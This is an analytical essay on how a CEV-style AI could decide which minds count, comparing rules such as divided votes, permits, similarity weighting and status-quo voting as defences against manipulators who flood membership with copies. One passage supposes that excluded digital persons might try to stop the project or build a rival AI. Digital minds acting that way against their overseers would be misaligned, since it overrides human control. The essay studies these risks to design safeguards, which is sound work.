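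The human-only rule might also remove the members who would speak for digital persons. Suppose that half the population uploads before the AI fixes its membership, and that 80 percent of those who upload want strong protection for digital persons, compared with 30 percent of those who stay biological. Excluding the uploads would lower support among members from 55 percent to 30 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Women who couldn't vote in 1820 could at least try to persuade the husbands and sons they lived with. People who refuse to upload, perhaps because they think uploads are not really alive, might be the people Joan would least want to represent her.

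### If most people would accept cruelty

In an Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes the "selfish bastards" problem, a case in which representation through concern fails completely. In this hypothetical, the people building CEV discover that 90 percent of humanity, even after the best possible extrapolation, would approve of a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. This majority would enjoy its power so much that even the minority's very strong objection would not outweigh that enjoyment.

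Yudkowsky argues that the usual reasons for sharing control all fail in this case. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to its victims. The majority did not support the project, so Fred and Grace would break no bargain by ignoring the majority's wishes. Nor can they defer to the majority's greater wisdom, because by assumption they would find its choice appalling even on reflection.

He tentatively suggests letting the contributors' extrapolated volitions veto the result. Contributors would be weighted by how much they contributed, and they could only accept or reject the result, so they could not use the check to write in their own wishes. Anyone the AI then left out of its second attempt for lacking concern for others could hardly object to the builders ignoring them, since they think it is fine to ignore others when strong enough to do so.

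This check would help Joan only if the contributors cared about digital persons. Adding her to the extrapolation base would make almost no difference, because with 8 billion human members, 7.2 billion would accept the cruelty and 800 million would oppose it. It would take 1.6 billion digital persons, all opposed, to raise the opposition to a quarter of the weight, and 6.4 billion to raise it to half. Membership would therefore protect digital persons only once they formed a large bloc, which is also when the builders have most reason to worry about who made the digital persons and why.

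Moret's rule would do better here than one that added only the uploads alive at the start. If every new sentient being becomes a member as soon as it exists, someone who creates a billion victims also creates a billion members who oppose the cruelty, which makes it harder to continue. Under a human-only rule, new victims never gain any weight. A cruel maker could try to get around Moret's rule by designing victims who approve of their treatment, but that would at least take some work.

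A small group can be dangerous too, depending on how the AI combines wishes. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one method. Under that method, members bargain over the outcome, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of members sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that for everyone else the best outcome is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. Failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent could demand that the AI use all resources their way in return for not creating hell.

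Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the method. The same flaw would matter for an open extrapolation base. At the earlier price for compressed copies, a maker could buy 1 percent of the weight for about $1.6 million, and could design minds that really want hell for everyone else, which would threaten Joan and her sister equally.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Builders can err by excluding genuine digital persons or by admitting minds that let a manipulator take control. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

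Suppose that *p* is the chance that a manipulator captures an open base and *C* is the harm that this does to humans. Let *q* be the chance that the members of a human-only base would neglect digital persons, and *H* the harm that neglect does. A manipulator who takes control might neglect digital persons too, so let *k* be the chance of that. The expected harm from each rule is then

human-only: *q* × *H*

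open: *p* × (*C* + *k* × *H*)

This leaves out the insult Joan suffers by losing her place. Its assumptions also favor both rules, since they are that nobody can capture a human-only base and that an open base always protects digital persons unless someone captures it. In the table, *C* is 100, and the other numbers are invented to show what changes the answer.

| *p* | *q* | *H* | *k* | Expected harm, human-only | Expected harm, open |
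|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 100 | 0% | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 0% | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 120 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 12 |
| 20% | 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 120 |

In the first row, neglecting digital persons is about as bad as losing control to a manipulator, and the human-only rule does better because capture is more likely. In the second row, neglect is ten times worse, as it might be if digital persons far outnumbered humans, and the open rule does better. The third row adds an even chance that the manipulator would also neglect digital persons, and the human-only rule does better again. The last two rows show that either a small risk of capture or a large risk of human neglect favors the open rule.

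When *H* is very large, *C* hardly matters, and the human-only rule does better whenever *p* × *k* is greater than *q*. The choice then depends on whether digital persons are more likely to suffer under a manipulator or under ordinary humans who have thought things over. So the size of *H* does not settle the matter in favor of the open rule, even for someone who thinks, as Moret does, that the suffering of digital minds could dwarf every other concern.

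Moret gives a reason to think *q* is high. People already cause enormous suffering to farm animals for taste, and if men had treated women that way, nobody would trust a CEV that extrapolated only men. This evidence is weaker for Joan, who can talk to the members and is related to some of them, than for digital minds that seem alien. As for *k*, someone who mass-produces minds to gain power has already shown a willingness to use them. But a manipulator might sincerely care about those minds, as the church might care about its trillion believers while making everyone else miserable.

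The harm to each side also depends on how much people insist on having. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. If total well-being is all that matters, giving those minds 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent would be nearly as good as giving the digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Human members who understood this could be generous to digital persons while giving up little, but a faction built to want the whole world would not be interested in dividing it.

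Reversibility favors the human-only rule only if the members would want to admit Joan later, even though they may never be able to remove a manufactured majority. Kind members will correct the mistake, and Joan will probably have suffered little in the meantime, but members like Yudkowsky's 90 percent will never correct it. The mistake is therefore easiest to reverse when it does the least harm, so builders who have already assumed that *q* is low should not count reversibility as a separate advantage.

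People can make the exclusion easier to reverse by keeping digital persons intact. If an emergency forced people to switch Joan off, the reversible off-switch that Alexander and Simon defend would let them wake her later and give her back what she had lost. Bostrom and Shulman likewise propose preserving the states of early AIs so that people can compensate them when it is safe. Saving Joan would not make up for everything, though, because if she woke after forty years, her husband would probably be dead.

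Exclusion also has risks for humans. Alexander and Simon argue that advanced AIs may be less willing to cooperate with people who treat them as objects to delete at will, and that conflict could follow if their legal status falls short of what they think they deserve. The risk would depend on how many digital persons there were and how much influence they had. If millions of them ran power grids and research labs, and learned that the most important decision in history would leave them out, some might try to stop the project or build a rival AI that counted them.

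## Rules that admit digital minds and still limit copying

The human-only rule excludes Joan, the uploaded teacher, in order to exclude Dr. Evil's trillion copies. If another rule kept out the copies but still counted her, builders would have little reason to exclude her. Such a rule has to work for exact copies, copies whose memories have diverged, purpose-built minds, and fakes that feel nothing.

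### One vote for each original person

Shulman and Bostrom suggest making people share a vote with their duplicates. Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* applies the same idea to uploads. An upload would inherit one vote and share it with any copies, and with the original person if that person survives the scan. Dearnaley leaves open whether they would all split the vote or give it to one of them.

Suppose Joan makes 999 copies of herself, and each of the 1,000 Joans gets a thousandth of a member's vote. If they all want the same thing, together they add one vote for it, as Joan did alone. If 600 want more hospitals and 400 want more computers, they add a net fifth of a vote for hospitals.

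The split has to follow descent, or a copy could take voting power from the other Joans by copying itself. Suppose one of the copies makes nine more. If all 1,009 Joans divide the vote equally again, the ten who come from that copy hold almost 1 percent of it, up from 0.1 percent. A copy who made a trillion more could take nearly the whole vote. If the split follows descent, the copy and its nine duplicates share the thousandth that the copy already had.

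Theft is harder to deal with. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating software can amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind. If every copy automatically took half of its original's vote, Joan would lose half of her vote when a thief ran a stolen copy of her file. A different rule could let her keep her whole vote until she chose to share it, but then the stolen copy, who is as much a person as Joan, would have no vote.

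Divided votes work equally well against exact and diverged copies because only ancestry matters, so nobody has to decide how different two minds must be to count as two. Fake uploads are more of a problem. Dearnaley allows that an upload might be a statistical model trained on data about a person, with no emulated neurons. A company could train a chatbot on a dead man's emails, adjust its politics and present it as his upload. But each fake needs a real person whose vote nobody else is using. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a company that faked everyone who died in a year would gain about 0.75 percent of the voting weight.

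Purpose-built minds have no human original, so they inherit nothing. That keeps out the church's trillion believers, but it also keeps out a digital person whom a company designed from scratch, even if she has friends and a job and wasn't made to sway anything. She would be in the same position as Joan is under the human-only rule.

Builders could admit her if her makers gave up some of their own voting weight to her. Suppose the church has a million human members, and each shares one vote with a million digital believers. The church still has a million votes, or 0.0125 percent of the total weight, however many believers it builds. But each believer has only about a millionth of a vote, which is little more than symbolic.

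If the maker is a company, it has no vote to share, so someone has to identify the people behind it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners. The proposal concerns legal liability, but a similar registry could show whose weight to reduce. Shareholders might well object to losing influence over the future because a company their pension fund invests in had built a mind.

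Letting people give away weight in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also creates a market in it, because a buyer could pay people to sponsor new minds with the buyer's aims. Sponsoring a mind would reduce the seller's own weight, whereas selling an iris scan does not. The AI could refuse any transfer that the giver's extrapolated volition would reject, which would probably stop most of these sales.

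Parents don't give up any voting weight when they have a child, so makers of digital minds who had to give some up could complain of unequal treatment. Dearnaley's criterion addresses this complaint, because a digital mind could have its own vote if producing it was as slow, costly and unpredictable as raising a child to adulthood.

Someone in *Ideas wanted* asked what happens if a person makes 100 clones before anyone stops it, since a hundredth of that person's property and guaranteed income may be too little to live on. Builders can avoid this problem by dividing only the vote, because nobody needs a full vote to survive. Dividing the vote is still unfair to an upload whose employer copied her a thousand times without asking.

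### Counting similar minds as about one

Another approach ignores ancestry and looks at the minds themselves. The more a mind resembles others, the less weight it gets. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop this idea for news feeds, where a propagandist can use AI to post one claim in thousands of different wordings. A single cutoff for what counts as a duplicate would not work well, because the propagandist could write posts that fall just outside it. They therefore average over many cutoffs. Applied to minds, a simple version of their method goes like this:

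1. Choose a way to measure the distance between two minds.
2. Pick a cutoff, and link every pair of minds that are at least that close.
3. Group minds that are linked to one another and have the same links to everyone else.
4. Give every group the same weight, and divide it equally within the group.
5. Repeat this for every cutoff from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

Imagine a population of three people who have little in common, Dr. Evil, and a trillion copies of Dr. Evil, where the distance between any two copies is a hundredth of the maximum cutoff. At the lowest 1 percent of cutoffs, every copy counts as a separate mind, so the copies get nearly all the weight. At the other 99 percent, Dr. Evil and his copies form one of four groups and get 25 percent. Their average share is 25.75 percent, barely more than the 25 percent Dr. Evil would have had alone.

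Berriaud and colleagues prove that near-duplicates can gain only a limited amount, however many there are. But the limit they prove rises with the square of the number of posts already in the feed, so it guarantees very little for a population of billions. In the same example with 8 billion people, all far apart, the copies get 99.2 percent of the weight at the lowest 1 percent of cutoffs and almost none at the rest. Their average share is 0.99 percent, about 79 million times one person's fair share. If the copies were half the maximum cutoff apart, they would get about half the weight.

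A maker can get around the method entirely by giving purpose-built minds one shared conviction and choosing everything else about them at random. The method would then treat a million allies as unrelated to one another. Fakes could be varied in the same way for even less money.

Builders might respond by comparing only the wishes that bear on the AI's decision. This would catch the allies, but it would also penalize people who simply agree. If 80 people want one thing and 20 want another, the method finds two groups and gives each half the weight. False-name-proof voting rules also produce a tie between a large majority and a small minority. A measure that considered both personality and opinions would let some allies through and take some weight from identical twins or from a religious community whose members all grew up with the same books.

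Whether that is a real loss depends on what the weights are for. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, who directs the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program at New York University, asks whether people vote to gather diverse perspectives that help find the truth, or to add up preferences. Many minds that reason identically contribute little to a search for truth, but if the purpose is to add up preferences, their number should still decide the outcome. CEV already gives its members the relevant facts and arguments, so the weights mainly determine whose preferences prevail. It is hard to see why people's preferences should count for less because they reached the same view as their neighbors.

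Whoever chooses the distance measure would also have a lot of power. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice open but say it should be transparent and agreed on, since media companies' revenue may depend on it. Much more than revenue would depend on it here. One participant in *Ideas wanted* remarked that a government that dictates how copies must differ so that they will vote differently might as well skip the vote and set the policy itself.

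### Limits on making minds

Governments could instead limit how many minds people make. Shulman and Bostrom mention two methods societies might use if human babies became almost free to produce. Would-be parents could post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or governments could issue a fixed number of permits.

A bond deters less than its size suggests, because the maker gets it back. At $20,000 per mind, about what it costs to raise a child in a poor country, the 81 million minds needed for 1 percent of the weight would require $1.6 trillion up front. But a maker who could borrow that at 5 percent a year and needed it for only a week would pay about $1.6 billion in interest. A bond based on a mind's needs would also be tiny for copies that sit in storage. The bond would have to be based on the value of the vote instead, and then ordinary uploads could not afford to have a digital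 child.

Permits put a firm limit on the number of new digital minds. With a worldwide quota of a million a year, someone who obtained every permit would need 81 years to create minds equal in number to 1 percent of the human population. The limit applies equally to copies, purpose-built minds and fakes, since each needs a permit. But the officials who issue permits could favor their own side's minds, as critics accused Liverpool's governing body of doing with freemen. Rival countries would also have to agree on one quota and trust each other to keep to it.

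Bostrom and Shulman suggest that limits could be enforced on private computers by a digital inspector that examines everything on a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. If the inspector's code were public, all sides could check how it worked. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide, and a well-encrypted archive of minds looks like random data.

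CEV's builders can avoid having to search for hidden copies by making a permit a condition of membership. Dr. Evil may hide a trillion copies from inspectors, but to have them counted he must reveal them and show their permits. The rule would also exclude unlicensed minds that someone made for ordinary reasons. A participant in *Ideas wanted* predicted that licensing would lead either to a huge majority of copies without rights or to an illegal underworld that the state brutally repressed.

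Another participant wanted to deter illegal copying by transferring the copier's own rights and property to the clone. This might deter someone who wanted to copy himself to get a servant, but it would not deter Dr. Evil, because his clone would have the same plan.

Waiting periods add little for CEV. If a new mind has to wait ten years for membership and the AI fixes the list of members only once, the effect is the same as closing the list ten years earlier.

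### A closed list with digital members

A closed list could include every digital person who exists on the chosen date. Anyone who made a mind of any kind after that would gain nothing from it.

A rule with a cutoff date, though meant to be generous to digital persons, could lead people to create huge numbers of them and then abandon them. If builders announce the date in advance, anyone with computers has a reason to fill them with minds before it arrives. Because only the number of minds matters, makers would choose the smallest ones that qualify. After the date, they would have no further use for those minds and might store or delete them.

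Backdating the list prevents a rush to make copies after the announcement, but not speculative copying before it. Suppose a maker can get 1 percent of the weight by making compressed copies for $1.6 million, but sees only a 1 percent chance that the copies will predate the list. Making them is still worthwhile if 1 percent of the weight is worth more than $160 million, which it surely is. People would start copying as soon as they expected anyone to build such an AI.

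A cutoff date before the first digital person existed would defeat them all. Everyone on the list would have been human on that date, but Joan could still be included after uploading if the list named *people* and let them stay on it when they changed hardware. She was alive on the date, so she would keep her place, and the AI would extrapolate her wishes from the upload instead of the brain. Her copies would have to share that place, as they would under divided votes. Digital persons with no human original would again get nothing.

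### A fixed share for digital minds

Builders could also give digital minds a fixed share of the weight as a group, say 10 percent, and leave the rest to humans. Copying could then never raise their share above 10 percent.

A fixed 10% share for digital persons would rarely match their share of the population. With a million digital persons and 8 billion humans, each digital person would have 889 times a human's weight. With 800 billion digital persons, each human would have 900 times a digital person's weight. Builders would also have to justify the 10% figure. Sebo wonders whether beings that seem less likely to matter should get less weight, but worries that humans would then rate humans highest while AIs rated AIs highest.

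A fixed share protects humans, but not digital persons, from copying. If a million digital persons hold 10 percent of the total and Dr. Evil adds a trillion copies to their group, the copies take almost all of that 10 percent and leave the original million with 0.00001 percent of the total. To prevent this, builders would need a second rule for dividing weight inside the group, such as one that traces descent.

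The share might not last either. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but much harder to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. They consider protecting humans with purpose-built minds, by creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. Under CEV, the AI would maintain the shares at first. But Yudkowsky meant CEV to find out what procedure people would want next, so members with 90 percent of the weight might choose a procedure that gives digital minds no weight. The other 10 percent could block this only if the AI required enough agreement.

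### Admission by the human members

Builders could start with only human members and let them admit digital minds later, which Yudkowsky's proposal already allows. Extrapolated members could know who made each mind and why, unlike examiners working before the AI runs. They could admit Joan and refuse Dr. Evil's copies without a simple test to tell them apart. Fakes would probably not be admitted either, since a very capable AI could inspect how they work.

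Builders could reserve decisions on admission for the original human members, so that the first group of newcomers can't vote in the next. But digital persons would still depend on those members' goodwill, as they do under the human-only rule.

The members could admit only minds that share their values. In *Ideas wanted*, someone proposed giving copies the vote once they had absorbed the values of the rest of the population. Someone replied that a hostile program could learn to answer like a typical citizen while hiding its real aims in code that nobody could inspect. An AI that can read the code might solve that problem. The larger problem is that if digital persons may join only when they agree with the members, their votes will seldom change anything, and those who most need a vote to defend themselves will not get one.

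### Favoring the way things are

The last approach assumes that some manipulated members will get in and limits what they can do. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always have the option of leaving things as they are. They repeat an example in which nine people choose among three proposals. Four prefer C, three prefer A and two prefer B, so C wins. But all five who voted for A or B would rather have no change than C. Without "no change" on the ballot, a bloc can win just by being larger than any other.

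Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, turn this into a defense against false voters. Let σ be the share of all voters who are false. In the worst case, every false voter supports a change. To be sure that most genuine voters also support it, the rule has to require more than

σ + (1 − σ) / 2 = 1/2 + σ/2

of all votes. False voters then cannot force through a change that most genuine voters oppose. The theorems about false names do not rule this out, because they assume that a voting rule treats all options alike, and this one favors the status quo.

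The drawback is that if the false voters all oppose a change, the genuine voters have to supply every vote needed to pass it. The table applies the rule to 8 billion humans and treats copies, which cost two cents each, as the false voters.

| Copies | Cost | Copies' share of all votes | Share of all votes a change must exceed | Share of humans it must exceed if every copy opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
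| 889 million | $18 million | 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 2 billion | $40 million | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 billion | $80 million | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100%, so it cannot pass |
| 1 trillion | $20 billion | 99.2% | 99.6% | It cannot pass |

Even with a trillion copies, Dr. Evil could not impose anything unless about half of humanity agreed. But false voters with at least one-third of the votes can veto every change, and he could get that share for only $80 million. A veto might be all he needs, since it would keep the institute's AI from acting while he finished his own.

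The rule treats all four kinds of mind alike, and nobody has to identify which voters are false, but someone has to estimate how many there are. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. If builders assumed that 10 percent of voters were false when the true figure was 20 percent, a change could pass with the support of just under 44 percent of the genuine voters. If the copies really are minds, a sample cannot show that they are false, so builders would first have to decide which minds they regard as illegitimate.

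Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) show in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* that abstention weakens this kind of protection. Suppose three genuine voters prefer the status quo but two of them abstain, while two false voters support a change. The change wins by two votes to one. They propose adding imaginary votes for the status quo, and two of these would defeat the change by three to two. Nobody abstains under CEV, because the AI extrapolates every member. But Yudkowsky's 2004 version gives confused wishes less force, and purpose-built minds could have perfectly clear ones. Members who remain undecided after long thought might therefore have much the same effect as voters who abstain.

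This rule works much better combined with a fixed share. If digital minds hold 10 percent of the weight however many there are, builders know without taking a sample that manipulated ones hold at most 10 percent. They can then require 55 percent for any change. Even if Dr. Evil captured the entire digital share, he could not force a change that most humans opposed or block one that 62 percent of them wanted.

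### How the rules compare

The table shows what a maker could gain under each rule and what would happen to Joan, who uploaded once and never copied herself.

| Rule | Exact copies | Diverged copies | Purpose-built minds | Fakes | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided votes, uploads only | No gain | No gain | No gain, but all are excluded | Can take over unused human votes | Keeps her vote |
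| Divided votes, makers give up weight | No gain | No gain | No gain unless the maker can buy sponsors' weight | Same as for purpose-built minds, and can take over unused human votes | Keeps her vote |
| Similarity weighting | No gain | Some gain, which grows with their differences | Full gain if varied | Full gain if varied | Counted |
| Permits | Up to the quota | Up to the quota | Up to the quota | Up to the quota | Counted if licensed |
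| Closed list of all persons | Gain if made before the date | Gain if made before the date | Gain if made before the date | Gain if made before the date and they pass as persons | Counted if she was alive or running on the date |
| Fixed share | Up to the whole digital share | Up to the whole digital share | Up to the whole digital share | Up to the whole digital share if they pass | Counted, but copies can dilute her vote |
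| Admission by human members | Only if members admit them | Only if members admit them | Only if members admit them | Probably none | Depends on the members |
| Status-quo voting | A veto from one-third of the votes | A veto from one-third of the votes | A veto from one-third of the votes | A veto from one-third of the votes if they pass | Counted |

Divided votes come closest to matching the human-only rule's protection against copies, and Joan loses nothing under them. Their weakness is that a digital person with no human original gets either no vote or a small fraction of someone else's.

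### What counts as one digital mind

Most of these rules require counting minds. A quota limits how many minds people make, a closed list gives each person one place, and status-quo voting depends on what fraction of the voters are false. The count may seem obvious for an upload on a single computer, but it is not obvious for current AI systems.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several views of what the mind would be in a language model. The mind might be the model itself, meaning the trained program in general, or a physical instance, which is one piece of hardware running the model. It might also be a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware runs it. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues even if the company switches models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add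 views based on the character, or persona, that a model adopts.

Suppose a company runs two models on 10,000 chips. The models hold a million conversations, each 1,000 tokens long, and always play the same assistant. Half the conversations switch from one model to the other midway.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A persona, counted once for each model | 2 |
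| A chip running a model | 10,000 |
| A thread | 1 million |
| A virtual instance | 1.5 million |
| A single pass through a model, which processes one token | 1 billion |

Hardware is a poor guide, because a company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. The last row of the table comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that if anything here is conscious, it could only be a single pass of the model or the physical system running it. He argues that little besides the transcript connects one pass to the next, so the character who seems to last through a conversation is an illusion.

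Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the transcript. It stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and later steps use them. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token has 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens. They think this favors the virtual instance over the thread, though they also find two of the persona views promising.

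Makers could exploit any of these ways of counting members. They could open more conversations if each conversation is a member, or write more character descriptions if each persona is, which may be even easier. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats every running instance as a separate subject, while allowing that instances that share information might form a larger whole. That is a sensible precaution for deciding whom to protect from harm, but as a membership rule it would reward whoever ran the most instances.

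Uploads raise the same problem in a purer form. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably already exists somewhere, so on the one-experience view nobody could cause new suffering.

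Bostrom then imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a mind. Someone slices every wire and component lengthwise and slides in a sheet of insulation, leaving two thinner computers running the same program. He concludes that a second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond differently if its inputs changed. If the insulation leaks, he thinks the amount of experience may be somewhere between one mind's worth and two.

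If votes were allocated by number of experiences, a maker could double a mind's vote by dividing its hardware with a sheet of insulation. An engineer who ran Joan on two machines in case one failed would double Joan's vote by accident. Bostrom stresses that he is counting experiences, not persons, so his argument does not commit builders to allocating votes this way.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they try to hold AIs responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with other companies' AIs, and one of them breaks into a defense contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues avoid the question by making the algorithmic corporation answerable for whatever its AIs do. They expect the AIs in charge of each corporation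 to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since a mistake could lose them the corporation's money and computers. This could work well for lawsuits, but giving each corporation a vote would repeat Fenwick Island's mistake, because people can register more corporations.

Of these rules, dividing one vote among a person's copies depends least on how many minds there are. If Joan's thousand copies cast their one vote together, the AI has to know only that they all descend from her, not whether they are a thousand minds or one. The rule can also handle merging easily, since a mind formed from two others can hold the sum of their voting weights. But it works only if a mind has an ancestor whose vote it can inherit, and a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has no such person.
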